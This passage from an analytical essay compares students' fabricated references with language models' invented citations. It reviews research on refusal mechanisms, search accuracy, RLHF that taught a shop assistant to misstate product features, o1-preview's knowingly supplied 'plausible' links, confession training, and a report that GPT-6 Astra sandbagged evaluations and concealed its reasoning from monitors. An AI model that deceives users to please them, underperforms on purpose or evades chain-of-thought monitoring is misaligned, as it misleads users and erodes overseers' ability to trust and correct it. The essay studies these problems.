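The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the model was answering. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to describe. Across all 100 questions, however, strengthening the "known" feature made refusals only slightly less common. Removing the "unknown" feature had a much larger effect.

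Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had only been pre-trained, yet the features affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that a model learns to recognise names in pre-training, and that post-training then connects this ability to refusing.

Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When a user asks a question, features that favour a reply like "I can't answer" are active by default. Features for familiar names suppress them, so Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the default features stay active and Claude apologises instead of answering.

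In one of Anthropic's examples, researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one. The "familiar name" features were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. When they activated such features for Batson, Claude made up an answer.

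The Karpathy answer isn't strictly a fabricated reference, because the paper exists, but the same failure could just as easily lead to an invented title. A model that recognises a researcher's name has often learned something about their work, but it may not have learned any of their papers. The risk should therefore be greatest when a model recognises the name but hasn't learned the details. This is consistent with the finding that models do better on well-known topics, because they have usually learned the details of those topics too.

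Both studies have limits. Ferrando and colleagues had to strengthen the features until they were about twice as large as the model's whole internal representation at that point, and the effects were weaker in a larger model. Anthropic also had to intervene at levels much higher than those it saw in normal use. When it activated the "unknown name" features in the question about Michael Jordan, Claude still didn't decline to answer, so the mechanism Anthropic describes is only part of what happens.

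The studies also asked about named people and things, whereas someone who wants 20 sources on binge eating disorder usually doesn't name an author. The disorder is familiar to the model, which may be enough to switch off the default refusal before the model writes its first surname. That would fit GPT-4o's results on the disorder, where it wrote both reviews but invented more than a quarter of the references. To test this, researchers would need to trace how a model writes a whole bibliography.

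### What search fixes

A model that can search can copy a reference instead of producing it from memory, but it can still make mistakes in copying.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers. Each model had web search turned on and had to return an entry for each paper in BibTeX, a standard format for storing references. The models got 84 per cent of the individual details right, but only 51 per cent of the entries were entirely correct. Some entries had a single error, such as a wrong page number. In others the author, title and venue were all wrong, as if the model had returned an entry for a different paper.

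Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. But some of the gap could be because search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute a similar drop to this problem: on AI papers, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 60 per cent for those from 2025 to 35 per cent for those from 2026, although its training data stopped before either group appeared.

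The entries were more accurate when the model had less to do. An ordinary program fetched the official record for each paper, and the model then corrected its entry against that record. The share of entries with no errors rose from 51 to 78 per cent. Results were worse when the model had to search and correct the entry in a single step, because it changed more correct details to wrong ones.

Models that search the web can also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links from ten systems, most of which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced, and looked for the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, which keeps copies of old web pages. Between 3 and 13 per cent of each system's links were dead and had no archived copy. These pages probably never existed, though some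 may have, because the archive is incomplete.

This check helps to separate dead links that a model copied from links that it made up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate of apparently invented links, at 13 per cent. OpenAI's deep research system had a rate of 3.5 per cent. About two thirds of its dead links had once worked, so it probably got them from an out-of-date search index. None of the dead links from GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think these models may have been composing the addresses without drawing on their search results. Like a reference, a web address has a standard form, so a model could build one from a real website and the words of a likely headline.

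They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links. The share of dead links fell below 1 per cent for all three, including a drop from 16 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. So a model needs to have access to a search or checking tool and also respond to its results.

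A model may copy every reference perfectly and still cite works that do not support its claims. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than citing non-existent works and much harder to detect.

Better search also hasn't stopped false references from spreading in research papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and continued while search tools were improving. They suggest that the new tools may be partly responsible, because they add references automatically. Alternatively, each tool may have become more accurate while many more researchers started using one. We can't tell these explanations apart by counting false references in papers.

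The indexes that search tools use are also becoming less reliable. When several papers cite the same non-existent work, Google Scholar may create an entry for it, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become much more common since 2024. A model that searches for the work will find the entry and may treat it as proof that the work exists. The audit by Zhao and colleagues has a similar weakness. It accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so it would have accepted the non-existent Van der Geer paper.

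## Whether language models disregard what they know

A count of false references shows how often a model invents works, but not whether the model had any information that they were invented. The three students who cited Jill Thompson's report on young drivers differed in what they knew about its existence. Maya believed the report existed, Leo knew it didn't, and Ivy knew only that she had no idea whether it did. If a model has information that an article doesn't exist and cites it anyway, "bullshit" or "lie" fits better than "honest error". A model without that information has much less to disregard.

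Ivy's position is easy to overlook. A model could likewise know nothing about an article and still carry some internal sign of the gap.

Hicks and his colleagues doubt that models have beliefs, and *The Polite Liar* defines bullshit by what training rewards, so neither argument depends on what is inside a model. Whether a model already contains the information still matters in practice, because developers may be able to train the model to use it. Otherwise, the model will have to search an index.

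### The Bullshit Index

The 2025 paper *Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, proposes a measure of indifference to truth called the Bullshit Index. It compares two things across a set of statements. One is the model's internal belief in each statement, which is a probability from 0 to 1. The other is the model's claim, which counts as 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that the statement is false. The index is

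1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims, calculated as

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀)/*s* × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *M*₁ is the average belief in the statements that the model claims are true, *M*₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, *s* is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of claims that are "true".

Suppose someone asks a model whether four articles exist, and its internal beliefs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Here are four ways it might answer:

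| | Belief | Claims follow belief | Claims ignore belief | Claims reverse belief | Claims lean towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 0.9 | True | True | False | True |
| Article B | 0.8 | True | False | False | True |
| Article C | 0.2 | False | True | True | True |
| Article D | 0.1 | False | False | True | False |
| *r* | | 0.99 | 0.14 | −0.99 | 0.65 |
| Index | | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

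When the claims follow belief, the two averages are 0.85 and 0.15. The standard deviation is about 0.354, so *r* is 0.7/0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.99, and the index is about 0.01. When the claims are made regardless of belief, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so *r* is about 0.14 and the index is about 0.86.

A strongly negative *r* means that the model tends to call statements true when it treats them as false, and false when it treats them as true. Liang and colleagues interpret this as lying. The index is low here because, as Frankfurt argued, a liar's claims depend on his beliefs as closely as an honest person's do. So a low index is a sign of honesty only if *r* is positive.

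The last column shows a weakness in the index. This model answers "true" unless its belief that an article exists is very low. It answers "true" too readily, but it isn't indifferent, because the only article it rejects is the one with the lowest belief. Its index still rises from 0.01 to 0.35. If it answered "true" for all four articles, there would be no "false" answers to compare them with, and the index would be undefined. The index therefore can't score a model that answers "true" whatever its belief, though such a model seems about as indifferent as possible.

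The index also describes a set of claims, so it can't tell us whether any single reference is bullshit.

### A shop assistant that learns to please

Liang and colleagues tested whether training could raise the index. They used two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as assistants in a simulated online shop. In each scenario, a customer wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices of three options. The assistant has a list of each option's features, which may be incomplete. For the cheapest option, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it out. They compared each model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

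One customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. The list showed that options A and C had one, but gave no information on whether option B, the cheapest, did. Before the training, Llama-3-8b recommended C and noted that B's entry was unclear. After the training, it claimed that all three had the button and recommended B.

This was typical. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest option had the feature:

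| Feature in the assistant's list | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The row for absent features is the most relevant here. The correct information was in the model's input, yet after training the model contradicted it about two thirds of the time. Llama-2-7b's rate rose similarly, from 19 to 71 per cent.

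The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues also asked the models directly what they believed about each feature, and concluded that the training had mainly made them less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

That conclusion depends on how well Liang and colleagues measured belief. They asked a multiple-choice question and used the probability of the first token of the answer, which they acknowledge may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The only choices were that the product had the feature or that it didn't, so a model with no information had to guess. The trained models also answered yes much more often, which may explain part of the rise in the index, as in the last column of the example.

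The reward was also narrow. It favoured pleasing customers before they found out what they had bought, whereas developers of commercial chatbots usually reward many things, including accuracy. Both models are small and now old. The experiment shows that RLHF can make a model's claims diverge from the information it has, but not how often this has happened in the chatbots people use.

Liang and colleagues also measured four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and statements that are true but misleading. All four became more common after training. But when 1,200 people judged examples, they hardly agreed on which ones contained each kind. Their agreement scores were between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This makes the counts of misleading language harder to interpret, but it doesn't affect the index, which doesn't use those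 judgements.

The larger model GPT-4o scored 0.987 on another of the paper's tests, which suggests almost total indifference, but the score may be misleading. The test used only scenarios in which a product had a known drawback, and measured whether the model disclosed it. If the model believed in nearly all the drawbacks, its beliefs hardly varied, so we can't learn much from how they correlated with what it disclosed.

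### Asking for citations

Unlike a shop assistant with a feature list, a model writing references from memory doesn't have the answer in front of it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked at whether training has a similar effect on references. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to reflect, as when a model gains credit for invented references that nobody looks up.

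The study compared models at different stages of training on 900 questions from law, medicine and other sciences. Some called for well-known works, some called for obscure ones, and others had no correct citation. Post-training raised the rate of fabrication from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent. Asking for citations also raised it sharply in the post-trained models but not in the original pre-trained ones. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length doesn't fully explain the result.

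Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply citations when asked, whether or not they have any. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the study never changed the reward during training. Naboulsi does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone.

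### Questions about the authors

One way to find out whether a model has information about a reference is to ask it. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models to list 1,000 existing works each on computer science. They found no web match for 47 per cent of GPT-4's titles and 60 to 77 per cent of the other models'. They then questioned each model about its own titles without letting it look anything up.

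They asked some questions directly, such as whether a paper with that title existed, and counted how many of the model's ten answers were yes. They also asked who had written the paper, in three separate conversations, and checked whether the names matched. This idea came from the way detectives question witnesses separately and compare their stories. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model names Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as the authors of "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" in one conversation, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

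Both methods worked fairly well on GPT-4. If one real and one invented title were picked at random, the real one would score as more likely to exist about 89 per cent of the time with the best direct question, and about 88 per cent with the question about authors. The question about authors worked better than the direct ones on ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither method was effective on GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

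Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in this sense be said to "know" when it is hallucinating a reference. Rao and colleagues interpret the results similarly, suggesting that the model has enough information to avoid the error but doesn't use it while writing.

The direct question is better evidence of disregard than the comparison of repeated answers, because the model's own answer helps to separate real titles from invented ones. If a model names different authors each time, the researcher comparing the answers learns that it has no stable knowledge of the paper. But the model has access to only one conversation at a time, so it may have no indication that its answers conflict. Similarly, a man who gives a different birthday for his cousin every time you ask clearly doesn't know it, though he may feel sure each time.

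Even if a model can recognise that a title is unfamiliar, it may be able to do so only once the title is complete, because it writes one token at a time. It could therefore write a false title and then deny that the paper exists, without having ignored any information it had when it began. It could still add a correction, but the prompt in this study told the models to output only titles, which discouraged them from expressing doubt.

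The question about authors can also fail. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times credited it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The false title was close enough to the real one for GPT-4 to give a consistent answer, so this method would have passed it as genuine.

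### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of whether a statement is true in the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They usually use a probe, a simple program trained on labelled examples to tell true statements from false ones using those numbers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on three small models ranked true answers above false ones 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

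A probe can detect a model's false answers without reading the model's beliefs, so its success doesn't show that the model knew which answers were false. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect unsupported statements using the internal numbers of a second model, which reads the text but didn't write it. The second model's numbers don't contain the first model's beliefs, so a probe that works may only be picking up features of the text that any capable reader could notice.

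Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that the signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They asked Llama-3-8b and a similar model short factual questions and divided the false answers by whether they drew on something the model had learned about the subject. A model that answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a strong association between him and the city, but if it has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and answers that she was born in Portland, its answer has little to do with her name.

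To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produced its answer. If this changed the model's predictions a lot, they classed the error as one of association. They also tested whether existing methods could separate each kind of error from correct answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the methods scored between 0.86 and 0.93 for Llama on errors like the one about Johnston, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors like the one about Obama.

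Training also worked poorly on the errors of association. The model refused 82 per cent of the time after the researchers trained it to refuse instead of giving the other kind of false answer, but only 33 per cent of the time after the same training for errors of association.

Invented references may well include both kinds. A model that credits an article to a prolific researcher in the right field, or the false operations research book to Hillier and Lieberman, may be relying on a strong association, which might look much like remembering inside the model. An article credited to an unknown author, on a topic the model has barely encountered, is more like Johnston's birthplace. A sign that the model has recalled nothing would be evidence of ignorance, not of a belief that the article doesn't exist, so writing the reference anyway would be more like Ivy's bluff than Leo's lie.

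Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* that a model seems to represent errors in each part of a reference separately. They trained probes on references from the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each to detect errors in one part (authors, title, journal, year or DOI). The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on their own part but between 0.46 and 0.59 on other parts, so a probe that could detect a wrong author was almost useless for detecting a wrong title.

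Leo has one thought about the whole reference, that no such report exists. Chen and colleagues found no comparable signal in the model, but this doesn't prove that there isn't one. When a probe fails on a new task, the model may still represent the relevant information in a way the probe wasn't trained to detect.

To show that a model disregards information, we need to know how the information affects its output, as well as that it is present. Chen and colleagues identified small sets of neurons, the model's basic computing units, that were linked to errors in each part of a reference. Strengthening these neurons led to more errors and suppressing them led to fewer, whereas suppressing random neurons didn't help. Ferrando and colleagues found features for unknown names that made a model more likely to decline to answer. In these models, at least, the signals have some effect on the output.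 A model that invents a reference may therefore have had a warning signal too weak to outweigh everything else that favoured an answer, which would make the invention less like wilful disregard than it first appears.

### Reasoning about sources that can't be checked

Many newer models write out their reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. In its system card for the o1 models, OpenAI (2024) reported using another model, GPT-4o, to look for signs of deception in this reasoning. GPT-4o checked 102,443 responses by o1-preview to artificial prompts and flagged 180. OpenAI classed 43 of these as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that the model made something up and its reasoning contained evidence that it was aware of doing so. These occurred mainly when someone asked for articles, books, websites or similar sources and the model had no internet access to check them.

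The 43 cases are 0.04 per cent of all responses, but most prompts presumably didn't ask for sources, so the rate among requests for references must be higher. We also don't know how many cases GPT-4o missed. It was 92 per cent accurate on a small set of examples, but we can't infer from that how accurate it would be on a large set in which deception is rare.

In one example, a user who had been discussing detectors asked o1 to cite papers. It listed an article on X-ray optics by "Souza, D. A. & Santos, R. F." in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, with a volume and page numbers. OpenAI did a quick search and couldn't find it. According to OpenAI, the reasoning suggests that o1 knew it couldn't find or make up references. But the part that OpenAI printed doesn't show this. It contains only a statement that references will follow, and then the references. The evidence may have been in another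 part, which OpenAI replaced with a short summary.

Another case shows the reasoning more clearly. Futurism's *Scheming AI* reports that a user discussing brownie recipes with o1-preview asked for more references. The model's reasoning included statements that it couldn't access web addresses, but also that it should provide "actual or plausible links". It then gave false links without mentioning that it couldn't access web addresses.

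The online post *Why is o1 so deceptive?* disputes OpenAI's account of such cases, arguing that the model, if asked, would recognise that the user wanted real references. One commenter doubted that the model knew the links were false. Models can remember many real web addresses, and when the commenter asked the related model GPT-4o about one of the brownie links, it treated the link as real.

Both could be right. The model might not have known whether a particular link worked, but in its reasoning it still treated a plausible link as good enough for someone who wanted a real one. This is very close to Ivy's attitude. The words "actual or plausible" suggest indifference to whether the link is real, not a belief that it is false.

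OpenAI suggested that this behaviour might come from training that puts too much weight on satisfying users. It found no case in which o1 had tried to deceive someone for any other reason. This explanation fits the shop experiment, although OpenAI didn't test it by changing the reward.

### Training models to confess

If a model has information that it leaves out of its answer, developers could reward it for disclosing that information afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt at this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the main answer, the model writes a second text in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it did. The training rewards this "confession" only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. The model can therefore receive one reward for a misleading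 answer and another for admitting that the answer was misleading.

In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact, but in the letter it labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" as if the counts were exact. In the confession, it wrote that the counts were wrong.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4 per cent. This appears to be a share of all responses, so if the model broke an instruction in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess to about 22 per cent of its failures. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

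Confessions could be useful for references, since a model could report which works in a list it was unsure about. But a confession doesn't prove that the model was unsure when it wrote the list, because it may have spotted the problem only when rereading its answer. Nisbett and Wilson had a similar worry about people's explanations of their own behaviour, and tested it by asking outsiders to predict those explanations. A similar test for confessions would have a second model read the answer and write the confession. If the second model did just as well, the first model's confession wouldn't be evidence of private knowledge.

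*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) tested a related method on models with hidden objectives. The researchers trained a model to admit its factual errors and later questioned it about a secret objective. Its answers identified such objectives with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for a model without this training, which lied about them. A second model couldn't discover such a secret just by reading an innocent-looking answer, so this is stronger evidence that honesty training can bring out information a model already has. But a secret objective is much more definite than a lack of knowledge about an article.

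The method can also do harm. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, explain that the training examples include false answers so that the model has something to confess. They found that the model then made more factual mistakes on similar questions. A model trained this way might admit to more false references because it produces more of them, which a developer wouldn't want.

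### What written reasoning can still reveal

Reasoning like that in the brownie example is useful evidence. If a model writes that it can't check any sources and then lists some without a warning, we have a reason to suspect that it disregarded what it knew, which we wouldn't have from the list alone. But the absence of such a remark isn't good evidence of an honest error, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

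The chain of thought is now even weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests, it deliberately did badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Still, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of checking models that don't rely on the chain of thought.

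The problem may get worse with new designs. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more work without writing it down. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning.

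For references, at least, researchers can still ask a model follow-up questions about the authors, and those with access to its internal numbers can use probes. OpenAI also found that confessions remained effective when a model had written no reasoning before its answer. None of these methods would replace a clear statement in the reasoning that a source is made up, but they don't depend on the model writing one.

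### Error, disregard and deception

The false book attributed to Hillier and Lieberman looks like an error. GPT-4 named the same authors every time, and if the mistake came from a strong association, a probe might not have distinguished it from a real memory. A model that has learned the non-existent Van der Geer paper from hundreds of bibliographies is in a similar position. In both cases, the model has misleading information that supports the reference, and the most similar student case is Maya's.

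With the smaller Llama 2 models, neither kind of follow-up question reliably separated real titles from invented ones. These models may have had no usable information about which titles were real. "Guessing" therefore seems a better description of their false references than "disregarding what they know", unless someone finds a signal that the questions missed.

Disregard is more plausible if a model lists a title as real but answers, when asked, that no such paper exists. It is also more plausible if there are internal signs that the model recalled nothing, though the model may have detected this only after writing the title. The brownie links are the best example here of bullshit in something like Frankfurt's sense, because the model's reasoning mentioned its lack of access before it supplied them.

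To deceive a user, a model must have information that its claim is false, and the claim must serve some purpose by misleading the user. The trained shop assistant comes close to meeting these conditions. Its input showed when the product lacked the feature, and its training rewarded it for satisfying customers who believed the feature was there. But it claimed that the feature was present in 98 per cent of cases where it was and 68 per cent of cases where it wasn't. A consistent liar would have claimed the feature more often when it was absent, and a speaker wholly indifferent to the facts would have claimed it equally often in both cases.

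People may also disagree about whether the reward supplies a purpose or the model needs a motive of its own. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* points out that models caught misrepresenting their work tend to act embarrassed and then do it again, whereas a dishonest person would be more likely to get defensive or cover it up. On this view, models can look dishonest without a coherent motive to deceive. The 43 responses from o1-preview are the best candidates for deception about references, but OpenAI has published too little of the reasoning behind them for outsiders to tell how many were lies and how many were closer to "actual or plausible".

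## How far the cause is shared, and where the comparison with people fails

Even if a student lies about a source and a model only guesses at one, the two false references could have a common cause. The same incentive might act on students and models, or the same process might occur inside both. Or models might make up references because they learned from the writing of people who do.

### Three senses of "common cause"

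The claim about incentives is the easiest to test, because a researcher can change the reward and measure the effect. In such experiments, models guessed less when training stopped scoring an abstention the same as a false answer. To test students, a lecturer could set the same essay for two randomly chosen groups, ask one for five sources, let the other choose how many to cite, and then look up every reference. The studies of student bibliographies didn't do this, and Petrocelli's experiments asked for opinions, not sources.

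If the quota led students to invent more references, we would know that students and models both do more of what they are rewarded for. Pigeons also do this, so the finding wouldn't show that students and models are very alike. It would still be useful, because anyone who sets the reward can change it.

To show that models and students invent references by the same process, we need evidence about the steps involved, because different processes can give the same result. Claude and a schoolchild, for example, both get 95 for 36 plus 59, but they work it out differently. Models tend to credit made-up articles to researchers who publish a lot, probably because those names are common in the training text. If students invented references through similar associations, they should often do the same. The Toronto student's David Lake and Jill Thompson don't fit this pattern, since nobody could trace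 either of them, but one bibliography proves little. Recordings of students thinking aloud while they wrote would be better evidence.

The cause may also be shared at some steps and not at others. When Leo needs a surname for his fake report, he may take the first one that comes to mind, which could well resemble a model's choice of a likely token. But Leo has already decided to fake a report, and there is little evidence that a model makes such a decision first, apart from a few cases like o1-preview's brownie links.

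Models certainly learned what a reference looks like from references people wrote, but whether they also learned to bluff from people is much less certain. To find out, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with the bluffs and false references removed. Kalai and colleagues' theorem predicts that both would make errors, so researchers would have to measure how much worse the first model was.

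False references now also pass from models to people. Students hand in and researchers publish references that chatbots made up, and later models may learn them. When a student and a model give the same false reference, one may have got it from the other.

### Six factors compared

In this table, the student invents a source, as Leo did. The patient gives a false answer to a direct question, as Henry did about his marriage. The model writes references from memory except where noted.

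| Factor | Student | Confabulating patient | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for an answer over a blank | Yes, if nobody checks | Sometimes, to avoid embarrassment | Yes, in most tests and some training |
| Thin knowledge | Usually | Yes, often of his own life | Yes, for obscure works |
| Command of the form | Fair | Good, since he only has to talk | Very good |
| Cost of checking | A few minutes | High, unless he asks someone else | Impossible alone, low with search |
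| Awareness of inventing | Nearly always | No | Unclear, with some internal signs of ignorance |
| Intent to deceive | Usually | No | Little evidence of it |

The model, the student and the patient all lack knowledge but have a good idea of what an answer should sound like, which is enough to make a false answer plausible. The incentive is a well-supported cause for models, a likely one for students and only a partial one for patients. In awareness and intent, the model doesn't clearly match either the student or the patient. Unlike Leo, it isn't known to be lying, but it gives less evidence than Henry of believing what it says.

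Henry could check how long he has been married by asking his wife, but he sees no need to. Leo doesn't need to check, because he already knows that the report doesn't exist. Of the three, checking might give new information only to the model.

### Remembering the invention

Leo will probably remember making up Thompson's report. The University of Toronto's tribunal reached its decision nearly three years after the student handed in his work, and could still sensibly ask what he had known then.

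An early chatbot kept no such memory. Within one conversation it could reread its list of references but not the computation that produced it, and in a new conversation it had neither. Current systems leave more evidence. A search log records whether the system looked up a reference, and the system sometimes writes in its reasoning that it had no way to do so. The log is better than Leo's memory in one respect, because Leo can lie about what he remembers. But it mainly helps developers and those users who can see it.

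The difference in knowledge at the time of writing is harder to remove. The signals researchers have found inside models mostly indicate that a model has recalled nothing, not that it believes the work doesn't exist, so a current system answering from memory is still not in Leo's position.

### Answers that change

If the marker asks Leo again for his source on young drivers, he will name Thompson again, because changing his story would show that he made it up. A model that has learned nothing about a source may name a different one in every conversation, and semantic entropy measures this kind of variation.

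This comparison is slightly unfair to the model. It usually can't see what it wrote in earlier conversations, so asking it ten times in separate conversations is more like asking ten students who haven't spoken to one another. If each student had to invent a source, they would presumably invent ten different ones. Within one conversation, ChatGPT did repeat the titles it had given Alkaissi and McFarlane.

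A system that copies its references from PubMed should give the same details for an article each time, although it may choose different articles. So this difference applies mainly to models writing from memory, including current ones with search turned off.

### Real works that nobody read

Students who need another source seem to list a real work they haven't used more often than they invent one. This makes sense, because a catalogue search takes a minute or two and anyone who checks the reference will find that the work exists. A chatbot without search had no catalogue to copy from, and a real title was no easier for it to produce than a made-up one.

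Search removes that obstacle. A current system can fill a reference list with real articles that it has hardly drawn on, or that don't support its claims. This is much closer to what students do, so the comparison has improved on this point since 2023. A marker who only checks whether each work exists will therefore miss the more common fault in both students' and models' work.

### One model and millions of users

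A student's made-up reference usually reaches one marker, but a popular model answers millions of people. If it wrote ten million references a day and invented 1 per cent of them, 100,000 would be false.

A language model's errors are also correlated. A student who invents a source probably affects only one bibliography in a class of 100, but if all 100 students use the same chatbot for the same essay, a gap in its knowledge could lead to invented sources in many of their bibliographies. A second opinion from the same model may also repeat the mistake, as GPT-4 did with its invented operations research book.

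Search and checking reduce the rate of errors but not the number of people who depend on one model, so this difference holds for current systems too. It also has an advantage, because a developer who corrects the model improves the answers for all its users, while a university has to teach each new year of students separately.

### Honour codes, classmates and the fear of detection

A university can punish a student who makes up a source, and the student knows this beforehand. Researchers have mostly studied how the threat of punishment affects cheating in general, with made-up bibliographies as one form among many.

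Some American colleges try to discourage cheating with an honour code. McCabe (2024) lists four usual features: a signed pledge, exams without invigilators, hearings run by students, and some duty to report cheating by others. In *Academic dishonesty* (1993), he and Linda Treviño surveyed 6,096 students at 31 colleges, 14 of which had codes. Students at the colleges with codes admitted to less cheating, but the main influence was how much students thought others cheated. McCabe and Treviño found this link again in 1997, and their later review with Butterfield, *Cheating in academic institutions* (2001), describes how students see their peers as among the most powerful influences.

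Such surveys may make codes look more effective than they are, because students choose their colleges. McCabe himself thought that codes attract honest students and that students inclined to cheat look for colleges without them. Beliefs about classmates are also hard to interpret, because a student who cheats may tell himself that everyone else does it.

Zhao, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture*, combined 38 studies with 24,181 participants. They found a correlation of 0.37 between students' own cheating and the cheating they perceived among their peers. Perceived peer cheating therefore statistically accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in students' own cheating (0.37 squared). The researchers had removed nearly half of the original results as outliers, which probably makes the correlation look more certain than it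 is.

Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008), in *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, tried to separate the group's influence on the student from the student's influence on the group, which McCabe and Treviño's method couldn't do. They surveyed 2,060 graduates of the three main US military academies, about 17 per cent of whom admitted to cheating there, and estimated that each additional cheater led to between 0.61 and 0.75 others. If the true figure is about two thirds, and those others influence more people in turn, one additional cheater eventually results in 1/(1 − 2/3), or three, cheaters, including the first. Carrell and his colleagues treat this as an upper limit.

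Fear of punishment seems to depend more on the chance of detection than on the size of the penalty. Burrus, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Faculty Observables and Self-Reported Responsiveness to Academic Dishonesty*, review research on crime and cheating that mostly points this way, although some studies find that harsher penalties deter. They also mention a college where students admitted to as much cheating after it introduced an honour code as before.

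Their own survey of university staff covers a practice close to making up references. Across two rounds, 73 per cent thought it was cheating to add unread works to a bibliography to look well researched. The share fell from 77 to 69 per cent after the university brought in a new honour code. The drop could be chance, but the new code didn't specifically forbid the practice, which may make staff less sure that it is cheating.

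The psychologist Holly Tatum, who reviewed thirty years of research, is more positive and concludes that honor codes do work, apparently through teaching, social norms, reminders and clear rules. A blog post, *Honor codes work...when students are reminded of them*, describes experiments from 2023 in which students cheated less after a reminder of the policy or of the consequences. If codes work largely through reminders, a pledge that students sign once and forget is unlikely to stop them inventing a source three years later.

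### What deters a model

When training penalises a model for false references, the effect is more like forming a habit than like deterrence. A deterred student could still invent a reference, and may want to, but holds back because she expects the marker to catch her. Training changes the model itself, so that it produces fewer false references even when nobody is checking.

Penalties also seem to work differently on students and models. In the arithmetic of Leo's fifth source, a heavy enough penalty made up for rare checks. Training responds, to a first approximation, to the average penalty, so a developer can use heavy penalties in the same way, though rare penalties give a noisier signal. A lecturer probably can't rely on this, because research suggests that students respond only weakly to severity. Students also respond to how likely they think they are to be caught, whereas training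 depends on how often the checks actually catch something.

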